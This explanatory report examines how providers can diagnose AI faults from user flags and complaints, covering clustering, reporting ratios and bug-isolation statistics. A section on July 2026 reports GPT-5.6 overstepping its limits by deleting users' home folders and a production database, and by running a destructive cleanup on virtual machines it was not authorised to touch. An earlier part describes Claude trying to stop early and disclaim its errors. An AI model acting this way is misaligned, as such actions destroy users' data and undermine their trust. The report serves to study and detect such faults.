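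However, the baseline is weak. Files read per edit had already dropped from 21.8 in the first week to 6.3 in the second, so the average of 6.6 for the "good" period does not describe a stable state. If 72 edits were 6.2% of that period's total, it also contained only about 1,160 edits, compared with nearly 15,000 between 8 and 23 March.

The work had changed as well. In February Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project, and in early March he expanded to five to ten or more sessions across ten projects. Requests to the model rose from about 1,500 in February to more than 119,000 in March. The analysis acknowledges this expansion but attributes much of the extra use to Claude's mistakes. Newer projects and less supervision could also have changed how often Claude read files or a person had to step in, just as a change of users can change a flag rate even when the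 model stays the same.

The most striking figure, and the least reliable, comes from a script that detected Claude trying to stop early or disclaim responsibility for errors. The script went off 173 times in 17 days after 8 March and never before. But Vanik wrote it in response to such incidents, adding each phrase after Claude had used it, so a count of zero from before the script existed would not show that the behaviour was absent.

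According to the complaint, the decline also followed the gradual rollout of a setting that hid Claude's reasoning. bcherny replied that this setting affected only what users saw, and pointed instead to the switch to adaptive thinking on 9 February and the lower default effort in early March. Most of the fall in files read per edit came before March, so the three faults that Anthropic later described cannot explain it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* notes that the reported symptoms closely match those faults, even though Anthropic did not confirm every claim. The logs are good evidence that Claude's behavior changed in Vanik's work, but much weaker evidence about the cause.

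Complaints continued after the last fix. Nolan quotes a user who called Claude Code "barely usable" in the days around Anthropic's explanation. Such a complaint could reflect another fault, a delay in updating the software or lost trust. An engineer checking whether the fixes had worked would need to retest the specific faults, because the number of complaints could stay high for any of these reasons.

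### Deleted files in July 2026

Shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, users reported a fault far too rare to show up in any flag rate, and three of them explained what had happened. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026), the investor Matt Shumer wrote that the model had "just accidentally deleted almost all" of the files on his Mac, and days later the engineer Bruno Lemos wrote that it had deleted his entire production database. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, the developer Joey Kudish said the model finished its task correctly and then began a cleanup that destroyed data.

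OpenAI soon identified a likely cause. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex, said he had investigated "a handful of reports" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The deletions were most common when users had given Codex full access to the computer with neither a *sandbox*, which confines an agent to certain files, nor an automatic review of risky actions. The model tried to use `$HOME`, a setting that normally holds the location of the user's personal folder, for a temporary folder, and then deleted the personal folder by mistake.

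Counting flags alone would not have revealed this fault. If it struck one session in a million and there were a million sessions a day, it would add at most one flag a day to a baseline of thousands. Even among sessions with full access, one more flag would look like random variation. A thumbs-down could still have helped if it came with the transcript and somebody searched flagged sessions for deletion commands. But the company would have needed its own copy of the transcript, because agents often keep their logs in the same personal folder that the model deleted.

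A few descriptions were enough because the damage was severe and the user could hardly miss it. Investigators could confirm the mechanism without a statistical pattern, since a command that deletes the wrong folder is visible in the record of a single session. The conditions Sottiaux listed are less informative than they may seem, because an agent inside a sandbox can't delete files outside it. Cases without a sandbox would therefore dominate whatever the model's tendencies. Deleting a personal folder would not normally erase a production database, so the explanation fits Shumer's loss better than Lemos's, and several faults may have produced similar headlines.

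The reports also can't show how often files were lost. OpenAI called such incidents extremely rare but gave no rate. It had counted 4 million active Codex users in April, so three public cases would be fewer than one per million users. But the three cases leave out people who lost files and never posted about it, and the 4 million includes people who never used GPT-5.6 or never gave it full access.

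OpenAI knew before launch that the new model was more likely to overstep. Its system card reports that in a simulation of coding work inside the company, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case from internal use, an employee authorised the model to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). When it could not find them, it ran a destructive cleanup on three others. In a separate test of whether the model avoided overwriting users' work, however, it scored only slightly below GPT-5.5. Users' accounts later led OpenAI to one specific way in which the model's overstepping destroyed their files.

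The danger was not entirely new, either. In March 2026 a user wrote on OpenAI's forum, in a post titled *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, that Codex had deleted more than 370 GB of programs and personal files while it had full access. The post described the circumstances in detail but came months before GPT-5.6, so the cause may have been different. In August OpenAI changed Codex to check the target of a deletion command before running it, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026). Such a check can also stop mistaken deletions with causes other than the `$HOME` mistake.

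## Grouping flagged conversations to infer causes

If users of a chatbot flag 5,000 answers a day without giving a reason, and the provider has kept the conversations, staff can read only some of them to find out what went wrong. Software can group the conversations by content, so that people examine a few dozen groups instead of thousands of chats. It can also look for recorded properties other than the text, such as a failed web search, that are more common among flagged answers than among others.

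### From flagged chats to named groups

Anthropic built Clio, the best-documented tool for grouping chats by their text, to learn how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a series of steps that would work equally well on flagged chats.

First, a language model summarises each conversation by answering a fixed question, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out names and other private details. The antibiotics chat might become "the user asked whether antibiotics treat a cold". Another program converts each summary into an *embedding*, the kind of list of numbers that Morandi and Viswanathan used to group prompts by meaning. The embedding for a question about penicillin and flu would be close to the one for the antibiotics chat, and a request to fix a Python script would have one far from it.

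Clio then sorts the embeddings into clusters with k-means, a standard method. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, k, which can run into the thousands. The program places k points among the embeddings, assigns each summary to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of its summaries' embeddings, and repeats the last two steps. Every summary ends up in a cluster, even if it resembles no other summary.

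Next, a language model reads a sample of summaries from each cluster, writes a title and a short description, and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. Tamkin and colleagues estimate the cost at about $49 for 100,000 conversations, nearly all of it for the summaries. Finally, people check a sample of the results. For flagged chats, someone with permission opens a few conversations from a cluster and judges whether the title fits.

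The summarising model's instructions largely determine what the clusters will be about. If they are to describe what the user wanted, the clusters will be topics. Sharma, McCain and colleagues also used Clio to group descriptions of behaviour. In one of their clusters, Claude wrote ready-to-send romantic messages, often over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, and users accepted them with little or no change. A provider looking for the causes of flags could likewise ask the model what went wrong in each conversation, but its answer would often be a guess.

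### How accurate the groups are

Anthropic's staff checked each step by hand. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. They also reviewed 5,904 conversations that Clio had assigned to 183 clusters, and found that an average of 3% per cluster did not clearly belong. Cluster titles were accurate for 99% of clusters from random conversations and 96% of clusters from conversations that Anthropic's automated safety tools had flagged. The inaccurate titles for flagged conversations usually described the harm too vaguely.

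To test the whole process, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics. Clio grouped the conversations into small clusters and then matched each cluster to one of the 20 topics. This placed 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects, accuracy was 84%, partly because Claude was evasive about such material. When Clio also had to create the broad categories, it filed many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

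These are good results for topics, but they don't show whether Clio could find the reason for a flag. Some of its errors would also matter more with flagged chats. Its summaries of long conversations sometimes left out subjects and tended to keep the more harmful requests. If a user asked about drug doses, moved on to a spreadsheet and pressed thumbs-down because a formula failed, the summary might mention only the drugs. Human reviewers have trouble with such chats too. In Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025), three people labelled 100 conversations that users had shared, for example through feedback or bug reports. They agreed with Claude's labels 84% to 94% of the time, depending on the question, but found it hard to agree on a single topic because users mixed several together.

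Rare faults can disappear from the results. To protect privacy, Clio normally discards clusters with few conversations or few users. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on such systems, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of the cutoff. A fault that produced 30 flags could therefore be lost even if Clio grouped all 30 correctly. Anthropic does not apply the cutoff when its safety staff use Clio to look for abuse. Clusters can also duplicate one another, so a problem that looks minor in one cluster may be spread across several.

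### Tests on known failures

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, measured whether software can rediscover known faults. They used maths problems labelled by school skill and exam questions labelled by subject, and treated a skill or subject as a known fault if the model got at least a third of its questions wrong. They then used several methods to describe the patterns in the wrong answers, and another model scored the descriptions from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match).

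The simplest method was to give GPT-4o all the wrong answers and ask what they had in common. It scored between 2.9 and 4.5, depending on the model and the questions. Stringham and colleagues found that a description scoring 4 was usually detailed enough to be useful, while one scoring 3 often omitted something important and could mislead. IntegrAI, which clusters embeddings and then describes each cluster, never scored above 3.25. Another method that uses embeddings did as well as the simple one on some sets and much worse on others.

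Even the better scores are weak evidence that these methods can diagnose flags. The known faults were school subjects and skills, so finding them was again a matter of finding topics. The score also counted only the best match for each known fault. A method could list any number of nonexistent faults without lowering its score, but a provider would have to investigate them all.

Simply asking a model to sort the failures may not work for large collections. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) measured how closely GPT-4o's groups matched the correct ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The score fell from 1 with 100 artificial cases to 0.05 with 1,000. It fell much less with a procedure that built up the groups cumulatively.

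Some newer methods try to make the groups depend less on topic. *ProbeLLM* (2026) adds the model's answer and a verdict on it to the text it embeds, so that cases where the model failed in the same way can be close together. *FailureScope* (2026) compares tasks by which of many models fail on them, and finds that this organises failures better than the tasks' wording does. Its clusters are still only loosely separated, with a score of 0.12 out of a maximum of 1. A provider usually has only one model's answer to a flagged request, so to use this approach it would have to run the request on other models and judge their answers.

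### What a large cluster means

Suppose 10% of flagged conversations fall into a cluster about building websites and phone apps. Such work made up more than 10% of all Claude conversations in a sample of a million from October 2024, so we would expect a cluster of this size even if users flagged every topic equally often. To calculate a flag rate for each cluster, the provider needs to run a random sample of all conversations through the same process and assign them to the same clusters.

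Tamkin and colleagues did something similar to find errors in Anthropic's automated safety flags. For each cluster, they compared the share of conversations that the safety software had flagged with a language model's ratings of how concerning the conversations were. The two had a correlation of 0.71, but the software had wrongly flagged many requests for help with CVs, perhaps because they contain so much personal information, and many discussions of the fighting abilities of Dungeons & Dragons characters. A high rate of user flags in a cluster could also mean that people who ask about that topic complain more, whereas the safety software checks conversations whether or not the user complains.

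Drug regulators have no equivalent of the share of traffic because, as *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* points out, the reports they receive contain nothing about people who took the drug and had no problem. They compare reports with other reports instead. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) developed one such comparison on British data in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*. It checks whether a reaction makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about other drugs.

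For a chatbot, the drug becomes a model version and the reaction becomes a topic. Let a be the new version's flags on the topic and b its other flags, and let c and d be the same counts for all other versions. The *proportional reporting ratio* is

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)]

Suppose the new version has 1,000 flags, 100 of them on medical questions, and the other versions have 5,000 flags, also with 100 on medical questions. The shares are 10% and 2%, a ratio of 5. Allowing for chance, the ratio could be from 3.8 to 6.5. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* gives a typical set of thresholds for drugs: a ratio of at least 2, at least three cases, a lower limit for the ratio above 1, and a chi-squared statistic (a measure of how far the counts differ from what chance would produce) of at least 4. The medical flags easily meet all four, with a chi-squared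 of about 166.

The same flags could arise in several ways, the most obvious being that the new version gives worse medical answers. In every row below, the other versions gave a million answers. Of these, 20,000 were medical, and they drew 100 flags, a rate of 0.5%.

| What happened | New version's answers | Medical answers | Flag rate on medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers got worse | 200,000 | 4,000 | 2.5% |
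| More people asked medical questions | 200,000 | 20,000 | 0.5% |
| Everything except medicine improved | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 0.5% |

The ratio is 5 in all three rows. In the last row, medical answers are no worse than before, but flags on everything else have fallen from 0.5% to about 0.09%, so the medical flags stand out. A provider can tell the top row from the others because, unlike regulators, it has counts of answers. Even a flag rate five times as high might have an innocent explanation. The new version may have attracted doctors, who notice more errors, or one angry patient may have sent half the flags. The new version may also be correctly refusing more requests for prescriptions.

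Unrelated flags can also hide a real fault. If a slow server adds 4,000 flags on other topics to the new version's 1,000, the medical share falls from 10% to 2% and the ratio from 5 to 1. *Performance of subgrouped proportional reporting ratios* (Dauner, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) discusses calculating the ratio within subgroups to reduce both this masking and false alarms. A provider could do this by calculating the ratio separately for fast and slow replies.

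The choice of comparison group also matters. *The onset of posterior reversible encephalopathy syndrome (PRES)*, a study of two rare brain disorders in people who used decongestants, compared each decongestant only with other decongestants so that the patients would start with similar complaints. For the same reason, it would be fairer to compare a version of a model sold to hospitals with another version that hospitals use than with the free public chatbot.

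In drug safety, a high ratio is only a reason to look further. The European Medicines Agency calls such results "Signals of Disproportionate Reporting", which is accurate because they measure only reporting. Of the 481 signals that Evans and colleagues found in reports from 1996 to 1998, 70% were already known reactions, 13% probably came from the patient's underlying disease, and 17% needed further evaluation. Those reports named a suspected reaction, whereas bare flags come with no explanation, so the provider assigns each conversation a topic without knowing whether the user's complaint was about that topic.

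### Ranking recorded properties

Software engineers faced a version of this problem long before chatbots. A program might crash on thousands of users' computers, and engineers knew for certain only which runs had failed. *Bug Isolation via Remote Program Sampling* (Liblit, Aiken and colleagues, 2003) proposed recording a small random sample of what happens inside each user's copy of the program. Engineers could then make many crude guesses about the cause and eliminate the wrong ones.

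In the version that Liblit, Naik and colleagues (2005) describe in *Scalable Statistical Bug Isolation*, each guess is a *predicate*, a statement that is true or false at a certain point in the program, such as "this variable is zero". For a predicate P, they calculate

Failure(P) = failed runs in which P was true ÷ all runs in which P was true

Context(P) = failed runs in which the program checked P ÷ all runs in which it checked P

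Increase(P) = Failure(P) − Context(P)

Their example shows why Failure alone is not enough. A program tests whether a variable f is empty. If it is, the program sets another variable, x, to zero and then crashes when it tries to use f. Every run in which x is zero at that line crashes, so "x is zero" has a Failure score of 100%. But every run that reaches that line crashes anyway, so the Context of "x is zero" is also 100% and its Increase is zero. The empty f, the real cause, has a high Increase.

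The same calculation works on flags if we count each answer as a run and each flagged answer as a failed run. Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers and users flag 500 of them. The chatbot searches the web for 10,000 of its answers, and users flag 200 of those 10,000.

| Property | Checked: answers, flags | True: answers, flags | Failure | Context | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search timed out | 10,000, 200 | 1,000, 120 | 12% | 2% | 10 points |
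| Search was in English | 10,000, 200 | 9,000, 180 | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| Reply took over 30 seconds | 100,000, 500 | 2,000, 130 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 6 points |

Answers with English searches draw four times as many flags as the average answer, but only because they involve a search. Timeouts and slow replies both look suspicious, but they may not be separate problems. Liblit and colleagues test for this by removing every run in which the top-ranked predicate was true and recalculating the scores. Suppose all the timed-out searches were also slow. Removing them leaves 1,000 slow replies with ten flags. Their Failure score is 1%, against a Context of about 0.4%, so the Increase drops from 6 points to 0.6. Most of the flags on slow replies were probably about the timeouts.

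Liblit and colleagues rank predicates by a score that combines Increase with the number of failures a predicate accounts for. With F for the failed runs in which P was true and N for all failed runs, it is

Importance(P) = 2 ÷ [1 ÷ Increase(P) + log N ÷ log F]

This is meant to keep two unhelpful kinds of predicate off the top of the list. The first kind is true in many failures with different causes. Long commands, for instance, predicted crashes of all sorts because they use more of the program, and long conversations would probably do the same in a chatbot. The second kind is almost always followed by failure but describes only a special case of a bug.

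To test the method, the researchers put nine bugs into MOSS, a program that detects plagiarism, and ran it about 32,000 times. The method reduced 202,998 predicates to 21, and the top eight included a good predictor for each of seven bugs. Of the other two bugs, one never occurred and one never caused a failure by itself. In the five programs they studied, 10 to 40 failed runs in which the predictor was true were enough to identify a bug. This is encouraging for rare faults, which might produce only that many flags.

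But flags are much worse labels than crashes. In MOSS, the best predictors had an Increase of more than 80 points, because the program nearly always failed when they were true. Users leave most bad answers unflagged, so even a property that ruins every answer might have an Increase of only a few points. When Increase is that small, the Importance score depends almost entirely on it. The timeouts in the table score 0.18. A problem with very large attachments that drew 8 flags on 20 answers, against a Context of 0.5%, would score 0.36 and rank above the timeouts, although they drew 15 times as many flags. A provider would do better to look at Increase and the number of flags separately.

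The method also treats every unflagged answer as a success. The Increase scores still fall in the right order if users flag the same share of bad answers everywhere and never flag good ones. But in the earlier example, heavy users flagged 2% of their answers, compared with 0.38% overall. "The user is a heavy user" would have an Increase of about 1.6 points and might appear high on the list, even though no fault caused the extra flags. Invented citations that nobody notices would not appear at all.

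### From a group to a cause

A property such as a timeout points fairly directly to something an engineer can fix. A cluster of similar conversations often doesn't, because people can have different complaints about the same topic, and one complaint can come up across many topics. Suppose a bug cuts some replies short, and 400 flags fall into four clusters.

| Cluster | Reply cut short | Most common complaint | Other complaints |
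|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 30 | 50, needless refusal | 20 |
| Programming | 30 | 55, code that doesn't run | 15 |
| Travel | 30 | 40, outdated prices | 30 |
| Poems | 30 | 45, dull writing | 25 |

Short replies account for 120 flags, more than twice as many as any other complaint named in the table. But they are only the second most common complaint in every cluster, so a model that labels each cluster by its main problem would miss them. Ranking properties would reveal them immediately if the provider records whether each reply finished normally.

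Crash reports have the same weakness. Companies commonly group them by where in the program the crash occurred. In the programs that Liblit and colleagues studied, this information helped find the cause of only about half the bugs. Some bugs caused crashes in several places, and different bugs sometimes caused crashes in the same place.

Asking a model to describe the failure instead of the topic may still produce groups based on topic. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of language models working together, had GPT-4o mini describe what went wrong in 700 failed conversations, without suggesting any types of failure. The descriptions formed 16 clusters, each dominated by one of three families of task. The researchers chose 16 because it was the smallest number that gave this result, but using more clusters only divided the tasks more finely, without revealing new kinds of failure. They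 compared the descriptions by their words and word pairs, which probably favoured the vocabulary of each task. They also needed a rule against vague names, because the model that named the clusters could otherwise have called every failure of spatial coordination "verification".

Grouping by cause can also err in the opposite direction, by merging failures that have different causes. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) grouped 961 failures of AI agents by linking pairs that seemed to share a mechanism. If A resembles B and B resembles C, such links put all three together even when A and C have little in common. The links alone produced 23 groups, one of which contained 650 of the failures. Adding a check on the similarity of each whole group produced 505 groups.

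A model asked what went wrong in a flagged chat will nearly always find something, since most answers have some flaw, but that flaw may not be why the user flagged it. For example, if a user wanted a prescription and flagged a correct answer about antibiotics, the model might report that the tone was cold. One safeguard is to ask the model the same question about unflagged chats on the same topics, without revealing which chats users flagged. If it reports "too long" for 40% of flagged answers and 38% of unflagged ones, length explains very few of the flags.

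Huang and colleagues tested proposed causes more directly. For each one, they used software to build new tasks that kept the suspected trigger but changed the setting. For example, if an agent had analysed a spreadsheet and then stopped without saving its report, a new task might require it to query a database and save the result in another format. They counted an error as a persistent pattern in the agent's behaviour if they tested at least three new tasks and it recurred in at least two-thirds of them.

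| Result of the test | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Error recurred in none of the new tasks | 48 |
| Error recurred in some, but fewer than two-thirds | 26 |
| Error recurred in at least two-thirds | 20 |
| Fewer than three new tasks tested | 25 |
| Total | 119 |

Of the 94 explanations that received a full test, about one in five met the standard and about half (48) failed completely. Some of the 48 may still have been right about the original task, where the trigger might have mattered only in combination with something else. But the models that wrote these explanations had the full record of what the agent did and the result of an automatic check. Explanations for bare flags are based on less information, so providers should expect more of them to fail.

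*TRUE* (2026) describes a related test for reasoning problems. The test adds a suspected source of error to problems the model had solved, removes it from problems the model had got wrong, and measures how the results change. If removing a misleading detail from a question about medicines corrects the model's wrong answers, that is much better evidence of the cause than a cluster title.

Tests like these can show why a model made an error, but the user may have been complaining about something else. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) sorted 621 cases in which people had explained what they disliked about voice assistants. About 43% mentioned a robotic or unnatural way of speaking and 23% mentioned slow responses, with some people mentioning both. A written transcript without audio or timings would show neither fault. If the same people had flagged their conversations without explaining why, a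 model reading only the transcripts could have found a factual error in many of them, and engineers could have confirmed and fixed it without addressing what had annoyed the users.

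## Recovering the missing reason

Engineers can confirm a fault in a flagged answer without knowing whether that fault is why the user flagged it. To learn the reason, the provider can read what the user typed next, ask the user, or rerun the request and see what goes wrong. Each method takes more work than counting flags, so it helps to know how useful the reason would be.

### What a reason adds to "wrong"

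*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) measured this by planting errors in good answers. It used 500 difficult requests, such as programming and maths problems, with answers from OpenAI's o3. Another model then made four faulty versions of each answer by reversing a cause and its effect, leaving out an essential detail, swapping one name or number for another, or inverting a piece of logic. In one example, a command for deleting inactive user accounts loses its condition and deletes every account.

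The model that planted the errors also wrote three complaints about each error, in the style of a hurried user. One told the chatbot how to fix the answer, one described what was wrong, and one said only that something was wrong. A model then tried to repair the answer with one of these complaints or with none.

| Complaint | Gemini 3 Flash (larger) | Qwen3-8B (smaller) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% repaired | 49.2% repaired |
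| Something is wrong | +3.4 points | +10.3 points |
| What is wrong | +6.3 points | +16.7 points |
| How to fix it | +9.3 points | +31.6 points |

For both models, a bare "wrong" produced about a third of the gain that full instructions did. The weaker complaints were tested on only about 400 answers each, so the larger model's 3.4-point gain is barely more than chance might produce. For answers with cause and effect reversed, the larger model's repair rate fell from 84.8% to 79.6% with "wrong", but there were only about 100 such answers, so this could also be chance.

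The experiment doesn't test the main use of a bare flag, which is to pick one answer out of thousands. Every answer here was faulty, and even the models that received no complaint were instructed to look for gaps and inaccuracies, so "wrong" gave the models little information they couldn't have guessed. The complaints were also all true, because their author had planted the errors, but real users can be mistaken about what is wrong.

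To see whether the result held outside the laboratory, Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted complaints from real conversations. A model judged that only 47.9% would improve the answer for other people asking the same question. The researchers dropped the rest, which were personal, like a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. With the remaining complaints, the larger model resolved 89% of cases instead of 70%, and the smaller one 53% instead of 26%. These figures are less reliable because the model that graded the repairs agreed well with human reviewers on the planted errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but poorly on the real complaints (0.24). It also graded answers by whether they did what the complaint asked, which favours a model that has read the complaint.

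### Judges that miss the repair

A provider would probably use a model to check thousands of repairs, but the study found a serious problem with doing so. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed Gemini 3.1 Pro pairs of revised answers, one written with the complaint and one without, and asked which was better. Gemini did not see the complaint. They then looked only at pairs in which the answer written with the complaint had fixed the fault and the other had not.

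| Pairs in which only the answer written with feedback fixed the fault | Number of pairs | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 205 | 54.6% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 574 | 80.8% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 215 | 34.0% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 274 | 54.0% |

The judge could spot the planted errors when little else differed: it chose the original answer over its corrupted version at least 96% of the time. But a model asked to improve an answer rewrites much of it, and it makes more stylistic changes when it has no complaint to work from. The judge seems to have favored the more polished style and overlooked the planted error.

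Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that models are bad at judging the same errors they are bad at repairing. As the judge, Gemini 3 Flash chose the fixed answer in 87.7% of pairs involving errors it could repair unaided, and in 72.2% of pairs involving errors it could repair only with feedback. This difference supports the idea, but the paper's title overstates the finding. The larger model repaired most planted errors without help, so only a minority of cases involved users providing something it couldn't detect.

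When checking a repair, it is safer to ask the judge a question about the particular fault that has a definite answer, such as "Does this command still delete active accounts?" If asked "Which answer is better?", the judge may consider the headings.

### Reading the user's next message

Many users who never press a feedback button complain in the chat, which gives the provider implicit feedback with some information about the problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues sorted such feedback into praise and four kinds of complaint, which the antibiotics example can illustrate.

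| What the user does | Example | What the provider learns |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Do antibiotics work on a cold or not?" | The answer missed the point, but not how |
| Points out an error and corrects it | "No, colds are viral" | The fault, if the user is right |
| Points out an error without correcting it | "That's wrong" | Little more than from a thumbs-down |
| Asks for clarification | "Are you sure?" | The user has doubts or wants more detail |

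*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) used these categories to label every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Some of the conversations came from LMSYS, a collection in which people were mostly testing chatbots, and the rest from WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in exchange for their chat logs. Late in long conversations, more than half of the user messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative.

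That share is probably too high for ordinary traffic, since the LMSYS conversations came from a set in which earlier researchers had already found feedback. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma and colleagues cite another project that found feedback in only 3.9% of about a million ChatGPT conversations. Much of that feedback was as vague as "wrong". A provider that wants to know how often its users complain in the chat therefore has to choose a definition and apply it to a random sample.

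Liu and colleagues also tested whether software could find the feedback by giving whole conversations to GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and asking it to label each message. It sorted messages correctly into praise, complaint or neither 55% of the time and picked the exact category 49% of the time. It found 58% of the complaints, but only 30% of the messages it labelled as complaints were complaints. For the simpler question of whether a message contained any feedback, Liu and colleagues report an accuracy of only 42%. The 55% and 42% figures must come from different runs or different ways of counting, because a message sorted correctly three ways is also correct on the yes-or-no question.

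Newer models should make fewer of these mistakes, but they can't find a complaint that the user didn't express. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) improves on observers' opinions by using ChatGPT users' own labels of which answers disappointed them. Of 824 user messages in English, 17.8% followed such an answer. The paper compares several methods of identifying these messages by their precision, averaged over strict and lenient settings. Random guessing would score 17.8%.

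The best method using only the user's follow-up message scored 33.1%. It scored 32.0% using only the chatbot's answer, so the follow-up gave it almost no advantage. GPT-5.1 did worse overall, scoring 25.9% from the follow-up and 20.3% from the answer. One user typed "5 more" after receiving ten unusual uses for a brick. The user had marked the list as disappointing, but few readers would have guessed that from the message.

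Observers can also see complaints where users have none. In one Japanese conversation, the user corrected the chatbot about which television programme they meant but did not mark its answer as disappointing. Saito and colleagues suggest that the cues differ between languages. For example, repeating a request was a useful sign of dissatisfaction in English, but less so in their Japanese and Polish data. They had only 26 Japanese and 20 Polish conversations, so this is little more than a reason to check each language separately.

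A change of mind can look like a complaint too. Someone who asks for a cheap hotel and then writes "somewhere with a spa" may be unhappy with the suggestions or may have decided to spend more. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) found that models often fail to detect when a follow-up contradicts an earlier requirement and treat it as normal conversation. A model that misses the contradiction could wrongly label the first answer as ignoring a request the user had not yet made.

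### Is the content any use?

Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints are useful for training. They had GPT-4o mini replace answers that users had complained about, either by using the complaint to revise the answer or by answering the original request again from scratch. They trained two small models on each set of answers, and GPT-4 graded the trained models on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions written for the benchmark, while WildBench uses longer, more detailed requests from real users. These are the scores after training on WildChat conversations.

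| Training answers | MT-Bench: Vicuna-7B | MT-Bench: Mistral-7B | WildBench: Vicuna-7B | WildBench: Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written afresh | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Written using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training on the complaints improved answers to the short questions but worsened answers to the detailed ones. Training on LMSYS conversations gave a similar pattern, except that Mistral's MT-Bench score hardly changed. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to satisfy complaints learns to guess at unspoken wishes, which makes its answers worse when users have spelled out what they want. They also tried a method that used only whether feedback was positive or negative, as training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would. It improved Mistral, but it barely changed Vicuna's MT-Bench score and lowered its WildBench score.

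Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that biased judges hid the value of feedback. Their results make this plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation. In one comparison by Liu and colleagues, the automated judge saw the complaint and still preferred the answer based on that complaint in only 48% of cases for LMSYS and 44% for WildChat. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also expect their findings to carry over to training, but they tested only the repair of individual answers.

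The two studies also differed in how they handled complaints that reflected personal wishes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed these, which made up half of their complaints, whereas Liu and colleagues kept them. A complaint can be very useful for repairing the answer it refers to but a poor guide to what other people want. A provider diagnosing a model should therefore separate "you got the dose wrong" from "make it vegan" before counting either as evidence of a fault.

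### Sentiment in developers' prompts

The Google developers rated only 0.6% of their coding assistant's turns, but their messages revealed more than their ratings did. Nam and colleagues took nine weeks of logs from 372 of these developers, from March to May 2025, and used Gemini 1.5 Flash to grade the tone of each message from extremely negative to extremely positive. They treated the tone as feedback on the assistant's previous answer. Developers often paste in error messages, which the model tended to misclassify as anger, so a second step removed the pasted text and graded the rest.

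About 7% of the roughly 36,000 turns were negative (about 2,500), and 1% were positive. Together, that is more than 13 times as many signals as there were thumbs ratings, which totaled about 200, up and down combined.

To check the model's labels, two of the researchers read 50 turns from each category. The model's label matched theirs 75% of the time overall and 85% of the time for negative turns. Only 32 turns had both a thumbs rating and a tone that wasn't neutral. Tone and rating were significantly associated in those turns, but the sample is too small to show how often they disagree.

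The model may have missed many signals in the turns it labelled neutral. If the 50 neutral turns were a random sample of these, about a quarter of all neutral turns carried a missed signal. Neutral turns made up 75% of the total, so turns with missed signals would make up about 19% of all turns, more than twice the 8% that the method found.

The method also cannot assess the third of conversations that contained only one message from the user, because it grades later messages. Some of those developers had what they needed, and others presumably gave up. The researchers acknowledge that tone reflects what the user thinks of an answer, so a developer may be annoyed by correct advice or delighted with code that contains a subtle bug. They recommend using the method to find conversations worth reading. It is clearly better for that purpose than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since a message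 like "You forgot to handle the null case" gives an engineer something to look for, though one like "This doesn't work, fix it now!!!!" does not.

### Asking the people who flagged

The obvious way to learn why someone pressed thumbs-down is to ask. Cloudscape's guidelines suggest a box that opens after the click, with a short list of reasons and an optional text field. Designers can make users choose one reason or let them tick several. When a reply was both slow and wrong, a user limited to one reason has to leave out one of the problems. A user who can tick several can report both, but the provider can't tell which one prompted the flag.

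Most people close such boxes, and those who answer may have different complaints from those who don't. Suppose a chatbot receives 5,000 flags in a day, 2,000 about slow replies and 3,000 about wrong answers. People who waited too long are unlikely to spend more time on a form, so only 10% of them fill it in, compared with 30% of those who got wrong answers. The company could instead ask one short question of 200 randomly chosen people who flagged, and offer them a reward, such as a small credit.

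| | Form shown to all 5,000 | Question put to a random 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Flags about slow replies | 2,000 | 80 |
| Flags about wrong answers | 3,000 | 120 |
| Reasons received: slow | 200 (10%) | 40 (50%) |
| Reasons received: wrong | 900 (30%) | 84 (70%) |
| Slow replies as a share of reasons | 18% | 32% |
| Range if the silent could have had either reason | 4% to 82% | 20% to 58% |

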